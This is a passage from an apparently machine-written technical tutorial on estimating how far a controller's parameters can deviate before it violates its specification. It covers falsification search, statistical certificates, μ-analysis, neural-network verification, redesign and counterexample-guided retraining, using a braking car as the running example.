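If the starting state can vary, an inner search over starting states multiplies all these numbers. None of the methods needs access to the controller's internals, although gradients take far less computation if the controller and the simulator are both differentiable.

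If the margin is smooth and there are only a handful of parameters, a few jumps from different starting points are a sensible first attempt. If the simulator is rough or returns only pass or fail, an evolutionary search or a surrogate is safer. A surrogate is most attractive when each run is very slow, because fitting the model then adds little to the total time.

Whichever method finds a violation, the engineer can usually bring it closer to the nominal setting with few extra runs. Suppose a random search finds that the braking car fails at a friction of 0.4 with a delay of 1 s, which is 5.39 standard deviations from nominal. Ten bisection tests on the straight line to the nominal setting find a failure at a friction of about 0.65 and a delay of 0.68 s, which is 1.99 standard deviations away. Two more runs give the slopes there, and one jump based on them reaches a failure at 1.71, compared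 with 1.66 for the nearest failure.

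## What a search result proves and what it leaves open

In the braking car example, bisection and one jump led to a failure 1.71 standard deviations from nominal. The engineer can rerun the simulation at that setting and see the car overshoot, which proves that d* is at most 1.71. Without a formula for the stopping distance, she couldn't tell whether d* is 1.66 or 0.3.

A single violating run proves an upper bound on d*. A lower bound is much harder to prove, because the engineer must show that no run violates the specification at any nearer setting. There are infinitely many such settings, so passing runs can't prove the bound unless she also knows something about the settings she didn't test.

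A search can miss a violation that exists. On the lunar lander in the benchmark by Zhang and colleagues, their one-layer search found no violation in 30,000 simulations, although the controller fails at a distance of 0.020.

### Three sources of error

| What went wrong | Effect on the reported distance | How to check |
|---|---|---|
| The inner search missed a violating run at a nearer setting | too large | repeat the inner search with a bigger budget at settings just inside the reported distance |
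| The outer search never tried the region with the nearest failure | too large | restart from other settings or use another method |
| The simulator differs from the real system | too large or too small | test the real system |

Errors in either search always make the controller look more tolerant than it is. If several searches return different distances, the engineer should therefore report the smallest confirmed one, not the average.

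### What a hundred passing runs show

Suppose an engineer tests one setting with n independent random runs and sees no failure. If the true failure rate is p, the probability of this result is (1 − p)^n, which drops below 5% once p exceeds about 3/n. The 95% upper limit on the failure rate is therefore about 3/n. That limit is about 3% after 100 passing runs and 0.03% after 10,000. Showing that the rate is below one in a million takes about 3 million passing runs.

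This is weaker than strict satisfaction, which allows no violating run at all. The limit also applies only to starting states and disturbances drawn the same way as in the test. If the engineer rarely drew icy starts, it provides little evidence about safety on ice.

Runs chosen by an optimiser don't give even this limit, because it uses earlier results to choose later runs. Suppose a controller fails from 10% of starting states, all in one corner of the range, and the robustness value also has a harmless local minimum elsewhere. An optimiser that tries ten random starts and then spends 90 runs converging on the harmless minimum will miss the failure 35% of the time. A hundred independent runs would miss it about 3 times in 100,000. Optimisers are still useful because they often find failures too rare for random testing. An engineer who also wants a statistical limit can run a separate batch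 of independent tests.

Testing many settings weakens the limits further. With a separate 95% limit at each of 400 settings, as many as 20 limits could be wrong on average. The *Bonferroni correction* divides the permitted 5% chance of error among the 400 settings. With this correction, a hundred passing runs at a setting rule out only failure rates above 8.6%, rather than those above 3%.

### The gaps between tested settings

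A 20 × 20 grid is manageable for two parameters, but a grid for eight parameters at the same resolution has about 26 billion cells. At 100 simulations per cell and one second per simulation, covering that grid would take about 81,000 years.

Even a complete grid leaves the settings between its points untested. To cover them, the engineer needs a limit on how fast the margin Γ can change. If Γ can't change by more than L per unit of distance, a margin of m at one setting rules out any violation within a distance of m/L.

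For the braking car, with both parameters scaled by their nominal values, the margin at the nominal setting is 9.49 m. The stopping-distance formula limits the change in margin to 43.1 m per unit of distance within 0.22 of that setting. The margin can therefore fall by at most 9.48 m, so no setting within 0.22 causes a failure. The true l2 distance to the nearest failure is 0.265.

A single evaluation is enough here because the formula gives L. For a learned controller, the engineer could estimate L from test runs, but the steepest change might lie between them. If Γ jumps, no finite L exists. A surrogate model's error estimates have a similar weakness because they depend on assumptions about how smoothly the margin varies.

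### A search that moves away from the nearest failure

*Subset simulation*, the sampling method that Breitung tested, can miss the nearest failure even when its first samples spread in every direction. In his tests it drew 500 settings around nominal and kept the 50 with the lowest margins. It then generated new settings by taking small random steps from these, rejecting any whose margin exceeded the highest margin kept, and repeated the process until it reached failures. Multiplying the fractions kept at each stage gives an estimate of the failure probability.

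One of his test systems has two requirements, and the smaller of their margins counts:

| Margin | At nominal | How it falls | Reaches zero at |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.85 | by 0.1 per unit of u₁ up to 3.5, then by 1 per unit | u₁ = 4 |
| Second | 2.3 | by 1 per unit of u₂ up to 2, then by 0.1 per unit | u₂ = 5 |

The nearest failure is at distance 4. In the first round, about half of the settings with the lowest margins lie in its direction. By the second round, the second margin has dropped steeply, and only about one in a hundred of the eligible settings still does. The 50 settings that the method keeps will often include none of these, and the others lead to the failure at distance 5. A run that ends there underestimates the failure probability by a factor of about 100.

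Breitung reports the same error for his system with an S-shaped margin, but the formula he prints doesn't explain it. Subset simulation depends only on the order of the margins. Near the nominal setting, the S-shaped margin is the smaller one and falls steadily towards the failure at distance 4, so the samples should move towards that failure. The system in the table is therefore better evidence.

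Repeating a search may not reveal a mistake, because most runs can go wrong in the same way. Agreement between different kinds of search is stronger evidence, but it still isn't proof.

### Exact answers for finite models

If a system has a finite number of states, a program can examine every possible deviation. *Safe Environmental Envelopes of Discrete Systems* (Meira-Góes, Dardik and colleagues, 2023) does this for models of machines and the people who use them. The model of the environment lists which actions can occur in each state and where they lead. A deviation is a set of extra transitions, such as a nurse pressing a key out of order. Their tool computes all the largest deviations under which the machine still meets its safety requirement.

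One case study is the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine that gave several patients fatal overdoses. A nurse selects X-ray or electron mode, presses Enter, waits for a "beam ready" message and fires the beam. A component called the flattener must be in place whenever the machine fires an X-ray beam. Both the Therac-25 and its predecessor, the Therac-20, meet this requirement if the nurse follows the normal steps.

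The tool found that the Therac-20 tolerates strictly more deviations than the Therac-25. For example, if a nurse selects electron mode, presses the up arrow and switches to X-ray mode, she can fire the Therac-25's beam before the flattener has rotated into place. Hardware interlocks prevent this on the Therac-20. When the researchers changed the Therac-25's software to block the keyboard until the flattener was ready, it tolerated the same deviations as the Therac-20. They built the model from published accounts of the accidents, so the result shows that the method can expose a known fault but doesn't show that it would have predicted this one.

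The tool starts with an environment in which every transition is possible. It then works out which extra transitions to remove so that no sequence of actions leads to a violation. The worst-case running time grows exponentially with the product of the numbers of states in the environment, the machine and the requirement. For the faulty Therac-25, the theoretical bound is around 2^420 steps. The tool finished in 4.9 seconds with a shortcut that skips redundant combinations, but hadn't finished after five minutes without it.

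Meira-Góes and colleagues treat one deviation as larger than another only if it contains all of the other's extra transitions. This ordering doesn't give a distance, but an engineer could use the number of extra transitions as one. If the model allows every extra transition, any set that doesn't fit inside one of the tool's safe sets causes a violation, so the smallest such set is an exact nearest violation. The proof covers only the model, which can't gain new states. Friction and mass vary continuously, so the engineer would have to round them to a finite number of values, which would again leave gaps between settings.

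### Bounds for linear control loops

Control engineers can prove lower bounds for continuous parameters if the control loop is linear and the requirement is stability, meaning that disturbances die out. They use the *structured singular value* (μ), which Doyle introduced in 1982, according to *Stability analysis and μ-synthesis control of brake systems* (2008).

The engineer separates the loop into a known part M and an unknown part Δ that contains the parameter errors. Both are matrices, and "structured" means that Δ may have nonzero entries only in certain places. At a given frequency,

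μ(M) = 1 / (size of the smallest permitted Δ for which I − MΔ is singular).

If the matrix I − MΔ is singular, a signal can circulate in the loop indefinitely without any input, so the system is on the border of instability. The size of Δ is its largest singular value, which is the largest factor by which it can stretch a vector. If Δ is diagonal and each diagonal entry is a separate parameter error, its size is the largest error in absolute value, which is the l∞ norm of the errors.

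The minimum deviation distance for stability is 1 divided by the highest value of μ across all frequencies. *An Introduction to Disk Margins* (2020) proves that some destabilising error lies at exactly this distance and none lies closer.

Programs usually can't compute μ exactly, so they compute bounds on it. Because d* is the inverse of the peak, an upper bound on μ gives a lower bound on d*. A lower bound on μ gives an upper bound on d* and often a specific destabilising error, which is a counterexample. *A novel iterative method to approximate structured singular values* (2016) reports that the bounds often give only a coarse estimate.

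The usual upper bound on μ is

μ(M) ≤ the minimum over D of σ̄(D M D⁻¹),

where σ̄ is the largest singular value and D is an invertible matrix with DΔ = ΔD for every permitted Δ. Replacing M with D M D⁻¹ doesn't change which Δ make I − MΔ singular. A Δ smaller than 1/σ̄(D M D⁻¹) can't do so, because a signal would shrink on every trip round the loop. Each D therefore proves its own lower bound on the distance, and the program looks for the best one.

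For example, let Δ = diag(δ₁, δ₂), where δ₁ and δ₂ are separate errors, and let M have rows (0, 10) and (0.1, 0). Then I − MΔ is singular exactly when δ₁δ₂ = 1, so the smallest such Δ has size 1. The largest singular value of M is 10, so without D the proven distance is only 0.1. With D = diag(1, 10), both off-diagonal entries of D M D⁻¹ are 1, and the proven distance rises to the correct value of 1.

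The standard bound allows the errors to be complex numbers. *The Complex Structured Singular Value* (Packard and Doyle, 1993) is a tutorial introduction to this case. Complex errors can represent unmodelled changes in the size and timing of a signal, but a friction coefficient is a real number. If the same real error δ appears twice and I − MΔ is singular only when 1 + δ² = 0, no real δ can destabilise the loop. The complex calculation still gives a distance of 1, which is a valid lower bound but far too conservative.

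Restricting the errors to real values makes the calculation much harder. *Computational Complexity of μ Calculation*, by Braatz, Young and colleagues, proves that deciding whether μ exceeds a given value is NP-hard when some or all of the errors are real. In the worst case, the running time of every known algorithm for NP-hard problems grows faster than any polynomial in the size of the problem, and the paper concludes that exact methods are probably futile except for small systems. Fu's *The Real Structured Singular Value is Hardly Approximable* shows that μ is also hard to approximate.

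The proof can also leave some frequencies unchecked. *dkpy* (2025), which presents a Python package for these calculations, explains that in practice engineers check the upper bound on a grid of frequencies. A narrow peak between two grid frequencies would make the true distance smaller than the reported one.

None of this applies directly to a neural-network controller, which is nonlinear, or to a requirement such as stopping within 45 m.

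### Proofs about neural networks

Verification programs for neural networks often calculate with ranges instead of single values. The engineer chooses a range for each input, and the program works layer by layer, computing a range for every neuron that is certain to contain its true value. To verify a controller, the program must also compute how the system moves and feed the resulting range of states back into the network at each time step. If the ranges cover all deviations up to size r and every state in them satisfies the specification, then d* is at least r.

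Unlike falsification, these methods can prove a lower bound on d*, but a failed proof doesn't show that a violation exists, because the computed ranges may be too wide. For example, if a network's output is max(0, x + 1) − max(0, x) and x lies between 0 and 1, the output is always 1. A program that handles the two terms separately finds that the first lies between 1 and 2 and the second between 0 and 1, so it puts the output between 0 and 2. Over hundreds of time steps, such errors can grow until the ranges include a crash that can't happen. Tighter calculations reduce these errors but take more computing time.

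The program also needs the network's weights. *CORE-RL* (GS, Ravi and colleagues, 2026) notes that suppliers may withhold these to protect their intellectual property, so that customers can only send in observations and receive actions.

### Statistical certificates at chosen settings

*CORE-RL* is a test procedure for such closed controllers. In the main experiments, GS and colleagues add noise to the controller's observations and actions, with each noise level set to 0, 0.05 or 0.10 of the variable's range. This gives nine settings for each type of noise, and they run 10,000 independent episodes at each setting. An episode fails if the controller doesn't complete its task or if it exceeds a limit on unsafe behaviour.

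Each of the nine upper limits on the failure rate comes from the *Clopper–Pearson* method, which finds the highest rate at which k or fewer failures in n episodes would still have a chosen probability, such as 5%. When k is zero and that probability is 5%, this gives the 3/n rule. For 90% confidence that all nine limits hold, the Bonferroni correction allows each one about a 1.1% chance of error. With no failures in 10,000 episodes, the limit is then about 0.045%.

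A controller passes at a setting if its limit is at most 5%. These results are for controllers trained with TRPO-Lagrangian, a reinforcement learning method that penalises unsafe behaviour, with Gaussian noise:

| Simulated robot | Action noise | Observation noise | Observed failures | Upper limit | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Point robot | 0 | 0 | 2.9% | 3.3% | pass |
| Point robot | 0.10 | 0 | 3.0% | 3.4% | pass |
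| Point robot | 0.10 | 0.10 | 68.2% | 69.2% | fail |
| Car | 0 | 0 | 4.6% | 5.1% | fail |

The car fails even though its observed failure rate is below 5%, because the true rate could be slightly higher.

This kind of certificate requires no access to the controller's internals and no assumption about the shape of the failure boundary, but it allows some failures. Under strict satisfaction, the point robot's d* is zero because it failed in 287 of 10,000 episodes at the nominal setting. GS and colleagues present the passing settings as a certified operating region, but the statistical correction covers only the nine tested points. The tests could miss a failure between noise levels of 0.05 and 0.10. Testing eight parameters at three levels each would require 6,561 settings and more than 65 million episodes.

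### When the simulator is wrong

Even an exact d* applies only to the simulated system. If the engineer knows the simulator's maximum error, she can convert the result into a range for the real system. Suppose the simulated stopping distance of the braking car is always within 1 m of the real distance. Then the real car will fail wherever the simulated car overshoots by more than 1 m, and will stop in time wherever the simulated car has at least 1 m to spare. With the delay at 0.5 s, the real friction limit lies between 0.567 and 0.600. She can confirm the 1 m accuracy only by measuring real stops, preferably on surfaces whose friction is close to the limit.

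Accuracy near the limit is a particular concern when engineers replace a hand-built simulator with a *world model*, a neural network that predicts what a robot's cameras will see after each action. *WorldFailBench* (Zhang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether seven world models reproduce the conditions at which a robot policy starts to fail.

The researchers used RoboTwin, a conventional simulator of two-armed robots, as the reference. They changed the position, orientation or size of an object in small steps and ran the policy ten times at each step. When the success rates at neighbouring steps differed by at least 30 percentage points, they recorded the two conditions as a boundary pair. They selected 60 pairs, measured the reference success rates again with new random seeds, and ran the same policy ten times at each condition in every world model.

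| Changed property | Correct direction, best world model | Correct direction, repeated reference runs |
|---|---|---|
| Position | 68.5% | 100% |
| Orientation | 59.0% | 95% |
| Size | 75.8% | 100% |

The world models often failed to identify which of two conditions was harder, and they underestimated the change in success rate in 400 of 420 comparisons. In one task, the policy's success rate in the reference simulator fell from 100% to 0% when a bottle's angle changed from −60° to −80°. Four world models predicted an increase, one predicted no change, and the other two predicted a drop of only 20 percentage points.

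If a model misses such a drop, a search for the nearest failure may go past the real boundary and report a distance that is too large. A model might also predict failures where the policy works reliably, but the benchmark can't show how often this happens because Zhang, Tang and colleagues chose only pairs where the reference success rate changed sharply. On pairs chosen this way, any inaccurate model is likely to understate the change, so the 400 comparisons don't show that world models are too optimistic in general.

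The boundary test compares world models with a conventional simulator, not with physical robots, so the simulator's own errors add to those the test measures. An engineer who searches in a world model should at least rerun the nearest violation and some passing settings closer to nominal in a conventional simulator or on the robot.

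## Using the nearest failure to redesign or retrain

Once a violation has also appeared in a second simulator or on the real machine, the engineer needs to find its cause. She can start by replaying the run with the same parameter values, starting state and random seed. If the failure doesn't recur, something in the simulation is uncontrolled. If it does, she can reset one parameter at a time to its nominal value and see whether the failure goes away.

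Suppose a search finds that the braking car overshoots its 45 m limit by 16 cm at a friction of 0.73 and a delay of 0.86 s. The car stops after 42.7 m if only the friction is reset to 0.8, and after 38.0 m if only the delay is reset to 0.5 s, so this failure requires both changes.

The resets also check whether the search found the nearest violation. Under the l1 or l2 norm, resetting any changed parameter moves the setting closer to nominal, so if the violation is the nearest one, any single reset must stop the car from failing. If the car still failed after a reset, the engineer would have found a closer violation with one extra run.

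It also helps to compare the violating run with a passing run from just short of the failure boundary. The closer a faulty run is to a correct one, the fewer differences could explain the fault. Jha and Seshia (2014), in *Are There Good Mistakes?*, cite work on software debugging that uses this idea. With a learned controller, the engineer can look for when the two runs diverge and check what the network did just before.

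### Importance factors

Resets show which parameters a failure needs, but not how much each one contributes. Structural engineers measure this with *importance factors*, which they calculate from the design point, the failure closest to nominal in standard deviations. As Lemaître, Sergienko and colleagues (2018), in *Density modification based reliability sensitivity analysis*, explain, the design point can be written as

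u* = β · α,

where β is its distance from the nominal setting and α is a vector of length 1 that gives its direction. The importance factor of parameter i is α_i². The factors add up to 1 because α has length 1.

At the braking car's design point, friction is 0.86 standard deviations below nominal and the delay is 1.42 above, which puts the point at a distance of 1.66 from nominal. Dividing by this distance gives components of −0.52 for friction and 0.86 for the delay. Squaring them gives importance factors of about 27% for friction and 73% for the delay.

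An engineer can use the factors to decide which parameters to drop from later searches. If the failure boundary is flat, holding parameter i at its nominal value raises the distance from β to β/√(1 − α_i²). An engineer can drop a parameter whose factor α_i² is 1%, because doing so raises the distance by only 0.5%. Dropping friction from the braking example would raise the distance to about 1.94 by this formula and to 1.90 on the true, curved boundary.

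The factors depend on the scaling. If the engineer divides the parameter changes by the nominal values instead of the standard deviations, the nearest l2 failure is almost entirely a loss of friction, with factors of 96% for friction and 4% for the delay. Each set of factors describes only one failure, so a system with several design points has several sets.

Lemaître and colleagues propose a different index, which measures how much the failure probability changes if the engineer has misjudged a parameter's distribution. They shift the parameter's mean, keep the new distribution as close as possible to the old one in Kullback-Leibler divergence, and compute the new failure probability by reweighting the existing simulations. If the probability rises from P to P′, the index is P′/P − 1.

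For the braking car, the flat approximation gives a failure probability of 4.9%. Raising the average delay by half a standard deviation, to 0.625 s, increases the probability to about 11% and gives an index of 1.2. Lowering the average friction by half a standard deviation, to 0.76, increases it to about 8% and gives an index of 0.7. An engineer who can measure only one of the two averages more accurately should therefore measure the delay.

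### Changing the design

After the diagnosis, the engineer can change the design, search again with the same divisors and compare the new minimum deviation distance with the old one.

We could improve the braking car by lowering its speed from 20 m/s to 18 m/s, fitting better tyres that raise the nominal friction from 0.8 to 0.9, or fitting a faster computer and brakes that cut the nominal delay from 0.5 s to 0.25 s. The second column of this table gives the l2 distance to the nearest failure, with changes divided by the original nominal values of 0.8 and 0.5 s. The third gives the distance in standard deviations, which stay at 0.08 for friction and 0.25 s for delay.

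| Design | d* (scaled by original nominal values) | β (standard deviations) |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.265 | 1.66 |
| Speed of 18 m/s | 0.42 | 3.00 |
| Tyres with a friction of 0.9 | 0.39 | 2.26 |
| Delay of 0.25 s | 0.36 | 2.50 |

The tyres are better than the shorter delay on the first scale and worse on the second, which matches the importance factors: friction dominates the nearest failure on the first scale, and delay dominates it on the second. An engineer who computed the factors on the second scale (standard deviations) but judged the redesigns on the first would find that fixing delay, the "more important" parameter, helped less.

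Lowering the speed is the best option on both scales. Speed has no importance factor because the factors cover only the parameters varied in the search, and speed was fixed. A 10% cut in speed shortens the distance covered during the delay by 10% and the braking distance by 19%, so it helps against both kinds of error.

The importance factors don't account for how much the engineer can change each parameter, or the drawbacks of doing so. Halving a delay is a much bigger change than raising friction by an eighth. Driving at 18 m/s needs no new parts, but every trip takes 11% longer.

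A redesign can also change how much a parameter varies. If the new computer halves the standard deviation of the delay as well as its average, β rises to 3.32 instead of 2.50, the highest of the three redesigns. The engineer would have to measure the new delays to know which figure applies.

### Searching inside the design loop

With many possible designs, trying them one by one takes too long. *Reliability-based design optimisation* automates the process by looking for the cheapest design that is reliable enough. Mansour and Olsson (2016), in *Response surface single loop reliability-based design optimization with higher-order reliability assessment*, state the problem as minimising the cost C subject to

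Prob(g_i < 0) ≤ P_i for every requirement i,

where g_i is the safety margin for requirement i and P_i is the highest failure probability the designer will accept.

The most direct method uses an outer loop to generate designs and an inner loop to find the design point for each one. For the braking car, the designer might want the highest speed at which β is at least 3. The outer loop would try different speeds, the inner loop would return β = 1.66 at 20 m/s and 3.00 at 18 m/s, and the search would converge to a speed just below 18 m/s.

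The inner loop can work in two ways. The *reliability index approach* finds the nearest failure and checks whether it is far enough away. The *performance measure approach* fixes the distance at the required β, finds the lowest margin at that distance, and checks whether it is negative. For the braking car at 20 m/s, the lowest margin at a distance of 3 is −8.1 m, so the design fails the check. At 18 m/s it is about −2 cm, so the speed has to be very slightly below 18 m/s.

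The performance measure approach, which searches at a fixed distance, can take much less computation than searching for the nearest failure. Mansour and Olsson cite a car-crash problem with ten requirements, nine uncertain design variables and two other uncertain parameters. To reach 90% reliability, the nearest-failure method needed 26,984 function evaluations and the fixed-distance method needed 3,324. A designer who already knows the required distance may therefore do better with a worst-case search at that distance than with a search for d*.

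Other methods avoid running a complete inner search for every design. One finds the best design while ignoring uncertainty, locates its failures, tightens the requirements accordingly, and repeats. Another replaces the simulator with a simple formula. Mansour and Olsson, for example, fit a quadratic function to each margin and compute the failure probability from it without searching for a design point. With eight variables, each function has 45 coefficients, and fitting it takes 65 to 81 simulations under standard test plans.

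They also warn that, on their crash problem, every method that relies on the flat approximation produces designs whose failure probabilities far exceed the permitted limits. An optimiser can make this error worse than it would be for a single design. It searches for the design with the best objective value that passes the approximate check, so it tends to pick designs for which the approximation underestimates the failure probability. The designer should estimate the final design's failure probability again by sampling.

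### The retraining loop

An engineer can't make a learned controller more tolerant by adjusting a single number such as speed or delay, so she has to retrain it. Zhang and colleagues suggest using the violations their search finds to retrain the controller or to build a monitor that detects dangerous conditions at runtime. They test neither, so their experiments show that the search can find close violations, but not that engineers can use them to build a better controller.

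A retraining loop would look like this:

1. Search for the nearest violation and confirm it.
2. Add its parameter values and starting state to the training conditions.
3. Retrain the controller on the old and new conditions together.
4. Check that it still does its job at the nominal parameters and passes at all the earlier violations.
5. Search again from scratch, with the same distance, domain and budget.
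6. Stop when d* reaches the required value or the budget runs out. Otherwise, return to step 2.

Replaying the old violation is not enough for step 5, because a controller can learn to pass at exactly that friction and delay and still fail at slightly different values. Training on a small region around the violation, and some way beyond it, makes this less likely.

Retraining can also replace one failure with another, sometimes a closer one. Suppose a controller first fails at a distance of 0.12 because of low friction. After retraining, it brakes earlier on slippery roads, but it now reacts badly to a heavy load and fails at a distance of 0.09, so d* is smaller than before.

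Small changes in d* may also be noise, since repeated searches of the same CarCircle controller gave values that differed by 0.06. Training is random too, so the engineer should retrain several times and search each controller more than once.

### What retraining can cost

*Falsification-driven reinforcement learning for maritime motion planning* (Müller, Finkeldei and colleagues, 2025) applies a loop of this kind to simulated ships. The learned controller has to reach a goal and give way to another ship when the international collision rules require it. Each search stops at the first violation, so the counterexample it finds is not necessarily the nearest. The counterexamples are encounters with another ship, not changes to physical parameters.

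In each round of training, a search program created 16 new encounters. For each, it tried up to 320 ways of steering the other ship, which itself had to obey the rules, until the controller broke one. The encounters went into a pool of 1,024, where new ones replaced the oldest, and the controller trained on random draws from the pool. Müller and colleagues tried three search methods and trained a comparison controller on random encounters. They trained each version ten times, with 20 million steps each time, and tested all of them on 10,000 random encounters:

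| Result on random encounters | Random training | Training on violations |
|---|---|---|
| Reached the goal | 75.1% | 44.3% to 46.7% |
| A give-way rule applied | 21.0% | 33.1% to 37.6% |
| Obeyed the rule when one applied | 78.3% | 89.2% to 90.0% |
| Broke no rule, counting all encounters | 95.7% | 96.3% to 96.6% |

Training on violations clearly taught the ships to give way. But they reached their goals much less often, and they got into more encounters where a rule applied. As a result, the share of all encounters that involved a violation fell only from 4.3% to around 3.5%. Step 4 of the loop should catch this kind of loss.

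The difference was larger on difficult encounters, where the ships trained on violations obeyed applicable rules 72% to 73% of the time and the others 36%. However, the test favoured the ships trained on violations because these encounters came from their training pools. The training budget also excludes the simulations used to find the violations, up to 5,120 encounters per round, so the experiment doesn't show what random training could achieve with the same total computation.

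One way to limit such losses is to keep training on the original task. Chen, Cao and Shou (2026), in *Where Success Breaks*, do this with models that turn camera images and written instructions into robot movements. They first train a model on 50 human demonstrations per task and on simulated demonstrations. The model then attempts the task in 128 copies of a simulator at once, and a program records the stage at which each unsuccessful attempt failed, such as gripping or placing an object. The model earns partial credit for the stages it completed but none for the stage that failed. A separate term in the training objective penalises the model for departing from the human demonstrations.

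Chen and colleagues call this "failure-boundary learning", but their boundary is the point in a task where an attempt goes wrong, not a surface in parameter space. The failures are just the ones the model happens to produce.

They tested two models on a real robot arm, with 30 attempts at each of three tasks. With the new method, the better model succeeded in 84.4% of attempts in familiar conditions and 72.2% with different lighting, backgrounds and object positions. Ordinary reinforcement learning, which rewarded only complete success, scored 3.3 and 4.4 points lower, or three and four attempts out of 90. For the other model, the differences were one and five attempts. The new method did better in all four comparisons, but each difference is small enough to be due to chance.

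### A learned judge of safety

Retraining on a violation takes many simulations, because each change to the controller can alter the whole run. *Counterexample-Guided Repair of Reinforcement Learning Systems Using Safety Critics* (Boetius and Leue, 2024) proposes reducing this number by training a second network, called a *safety critic*, to predict the lowest safety margin that the controller will reach from a given starting state. The training program can then adjust the controller until the critic predicts a margin of at least zero, without simulating a run for every adjustment.

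The critic can be wrong, so the method repairs both networks in turn:

1. Retrain the critic until it recognises every known counterexample as unsafe.
2. Retrain the controller until the critic predicts that it is safe from all those starting states.
3. Simulate the new controller from the same states, and return to the first step if any run still fails.

A counterexample here is any starting state that leads to a violation. The method accepts any counterexample a search program finds, even if it is not the nearest or the worst. Friction and mass stay constant during a run, so an engineer could include them in the starting state and use the same method for deviations in them.

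Boetius and Leue point out that the loop might never end. After the first round, the critic trains on the new controller's failures and may no longer detect the old one's. The controller can then return to its original behaviour, which the critic now misclassifies as safe, and the cycle starts again. Keeping the old unsafe runs in the critic's training data prevents this. The paper contains no experiments, so it's unclear how often the problem would occur or how many simulations the critic would save.

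### When the loop never ends

A repair loop may never end, even if it keeps every counterexample it has found. In *A Robust Optimisation Perspective on Counterexample-Guided Repair of Neural Networks*, Boetius, Leue and Sutter (2023) study loops that repair a network without a simulator. Their counterexamples are inputs for which the network gives a forbidden output. In each round, the loop finds a counterexample, then chooses the best-performing weights that give permitted outputs for all the counterexamples found so far.

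In one example, a model with a single weight θ outputs θ − x for any input x from 0 to 1. The output must never be negative, so θ has to be at least 1. The repair step picks the smallest θ that keeps the output from being negative on the known counterexamples.

If the search always returns the worst counterexample, it returns x = 1 in the first round, the repair sets θ to 1, and the loop ends. If the search can return any counterexample, it might return 1/6, then 1/4, 3/10, 1/3 and so on, approaching 1/2 without reaching it. θ then stays below 1/2, even though every repair is correct.

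The example from Boetius and colleagues suggests that repair using nearest counterexamples could be especially slow, though they don't study this case. Suppose the nominal input and the starting weight θ are both 0. The model fails for every x above θ, so the nearest violation is always just beyond the current weight. If the search locates it to within 0.01, each round raises θ by 0.01 and the repair takes 100 rounds, compared with one round using the worst counterexample.

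A nearest-violation loop for a real controller could make similarly slow progress, because a mild violation just outside the boundary needs only a tiny correction. One remedy is to require a positive margin at each counterexample instead of zero. If the repair in the example must leave a margin of 0.1, θ rises by 0.11 per round and ten rounds are enough. Training on conditions further beyond the violation has a similar effect.

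Boetius and colleagues prove that the loop always finishes for linear models whose permitted inputs form a shape with flat sides, provided it uses the worst counterexample each time. The worst input for such a model is always at a corner, and there are finitely many corners, so the loop eventually runs out of counterexamples. They also prove the same result for single neurons of common types. It is not known whether the loop always finishes for whole neural networks with a bounded range of inputs, which is the case that matters most in practice. If the range is unbounded, the loop may never finish.

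### Nearest, worst or any counterexample

In practice, the worst counterexample isn't necessarily the most efficient. Boetius and colleagues repaired networks with two versions of the same search program, one that stopped at the first counterexample and one that continued until it had found the worst. The percentages for two of the tasks are in the slides of their conference talk:

| Which search did better | Handwritten digits (50 repairs) | Aircraft collision avoidance (34 repairs) |
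|---|---|---|
| Fewer rounds: first counterexample | 20% | 18% |
| Fewer rounds: worst counterexample | 56% | 79% |
| Less running time: first counterexample | 86% | 97% |
| Less running time: worst counterexample | 6% | 0% |

The remaining repairs were ties. Using the worst counterexample usually reduced the number of repair rounds, but finding it took so long that the whole repair was slower. Boetius and colleagues saw no repair loop run forever, although this is a risk in theory. Repairs of the digit network were even faster when a quick, incomplete search supplied the early counterexamples and the thorough program took over only once that search found no more.

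Finding the nearest violation takes longer than finding an arbitrary one. In a redesign or retraining loop, the extra search time is worthwhile only if it leads to fewer rounds or a better controller.

Jha and Seshia compare smallest and arbitrary counterexamples directly, but in loops that write programs. They allow any ordering of the counterexamples and ask whether a loop that always receives the smallest one can solve problems that it couldn't solve with arbitrary ones.

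For example, suppose the loop has to find a program that accepts exactly the whole-number points in the square from (−1, −1) to (1, 1), and it starts with a program that accepts every point. If each counterexample is the wrongly accepted point closest to the centre, the loop receives (0, 2), (0, −2), (2, 0) and (−2, 0), which determine all four sides. Arbitrary counterexamples might be a million units away, so success seems much less certain.

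If a loop can handle a set of candidate programs with one kind of counterexample, it provably can with the other. This result covers only whether the loop eventually succeeds, not how many rounds it takes, which matters to an engineer with a limited number of simulations. *A Theory of Formal Synthesis via Inductive Learning* (2015) relates the number of rounds to a known measure of how many examples a learner needs, but only when the number of candidate programs is finite.

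None of these studies retrains a controller on its nearest violations and compares the result with training on random violations or the worst ones, using the same number of simulations for each. A fair test would start all three from the same controller and count every simulation, including those used in the search. It would also need more than one measure of success, because d* alone would favour training on the nearest violations, and the worst margin in the domain alone would favour training on the worst. The failure rate under realistic parameter values and performance at the nominal setting would be more neutral measures.

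### Domain randomisation

*Domain randomisation* can train a controller without a search for failures. The engineer chooses a range for each parameter before training, and the simulator keeps drawing new values from these ranges during training. Because values such as friction and mass keep changing, the controller has to learn behaviour that works across the ranges.

The method is simple and covers many combinations, but few training runs cover rare problems. If a braking controller fails only at frictions from 0.70 to 0.72, and training draws friction evenly from 0.3 to 1.0, only 2.9% of the runs fall in the faulty band. A failure that requires three parameters to all be in the worst tenth of their ranges comes up in one run in a thousand. A counterexample loop can include such a case in every batch once the search has found it.

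Choosing the range is also difficult, because a narrow range may leave out the real conditions, while a wide one may include conditions that no controller can handle or make the controller more cautious everywhere. For example, a car trained partly on icy roads may drive slowly on dry ones.

Domain randomisation still trains the controller for reward rather than for the specification, so the engineer can follow it with a search for the nearest violation. If the violation lies inside the training range, the controller fails under conditions that training covered, and more training or a different reward may help. If it lies outside, the engineer can widen the range in that direction. The search has to cover a larger domain than training did to find violations of this second kind.

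### Warning thresholds during operation

If retraining doesn't make the controller tolerant enough, a *run-time monitor* could estimate the current parameters from sensor data while the system runs, calculate their distance from the nominal values, and raise an alarm before this distance reaches d*.

The alarm threshold has to allow for errors in the estimates. Suppose the braking car estimates its friction and delay from recent stops, and the estimated setting is always within 0.05 of the true one. If the car is certain to stop in time at every deviation below r, the monitor should raise the alarm when the estimated deviation reaches r − 0.05.

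To set r, the engineer needs a proven lower bound on d*. The formula for the braking car gave a bound of 0.22, which sets the alarm threshold at 0.17. At an estimated friction of 0.72 and a delay of 0.55 s, the distance is 0.14, so the monitor does not raise an alarm. The true distance is then at most 0.19, which is within the proven bound of 0.22.

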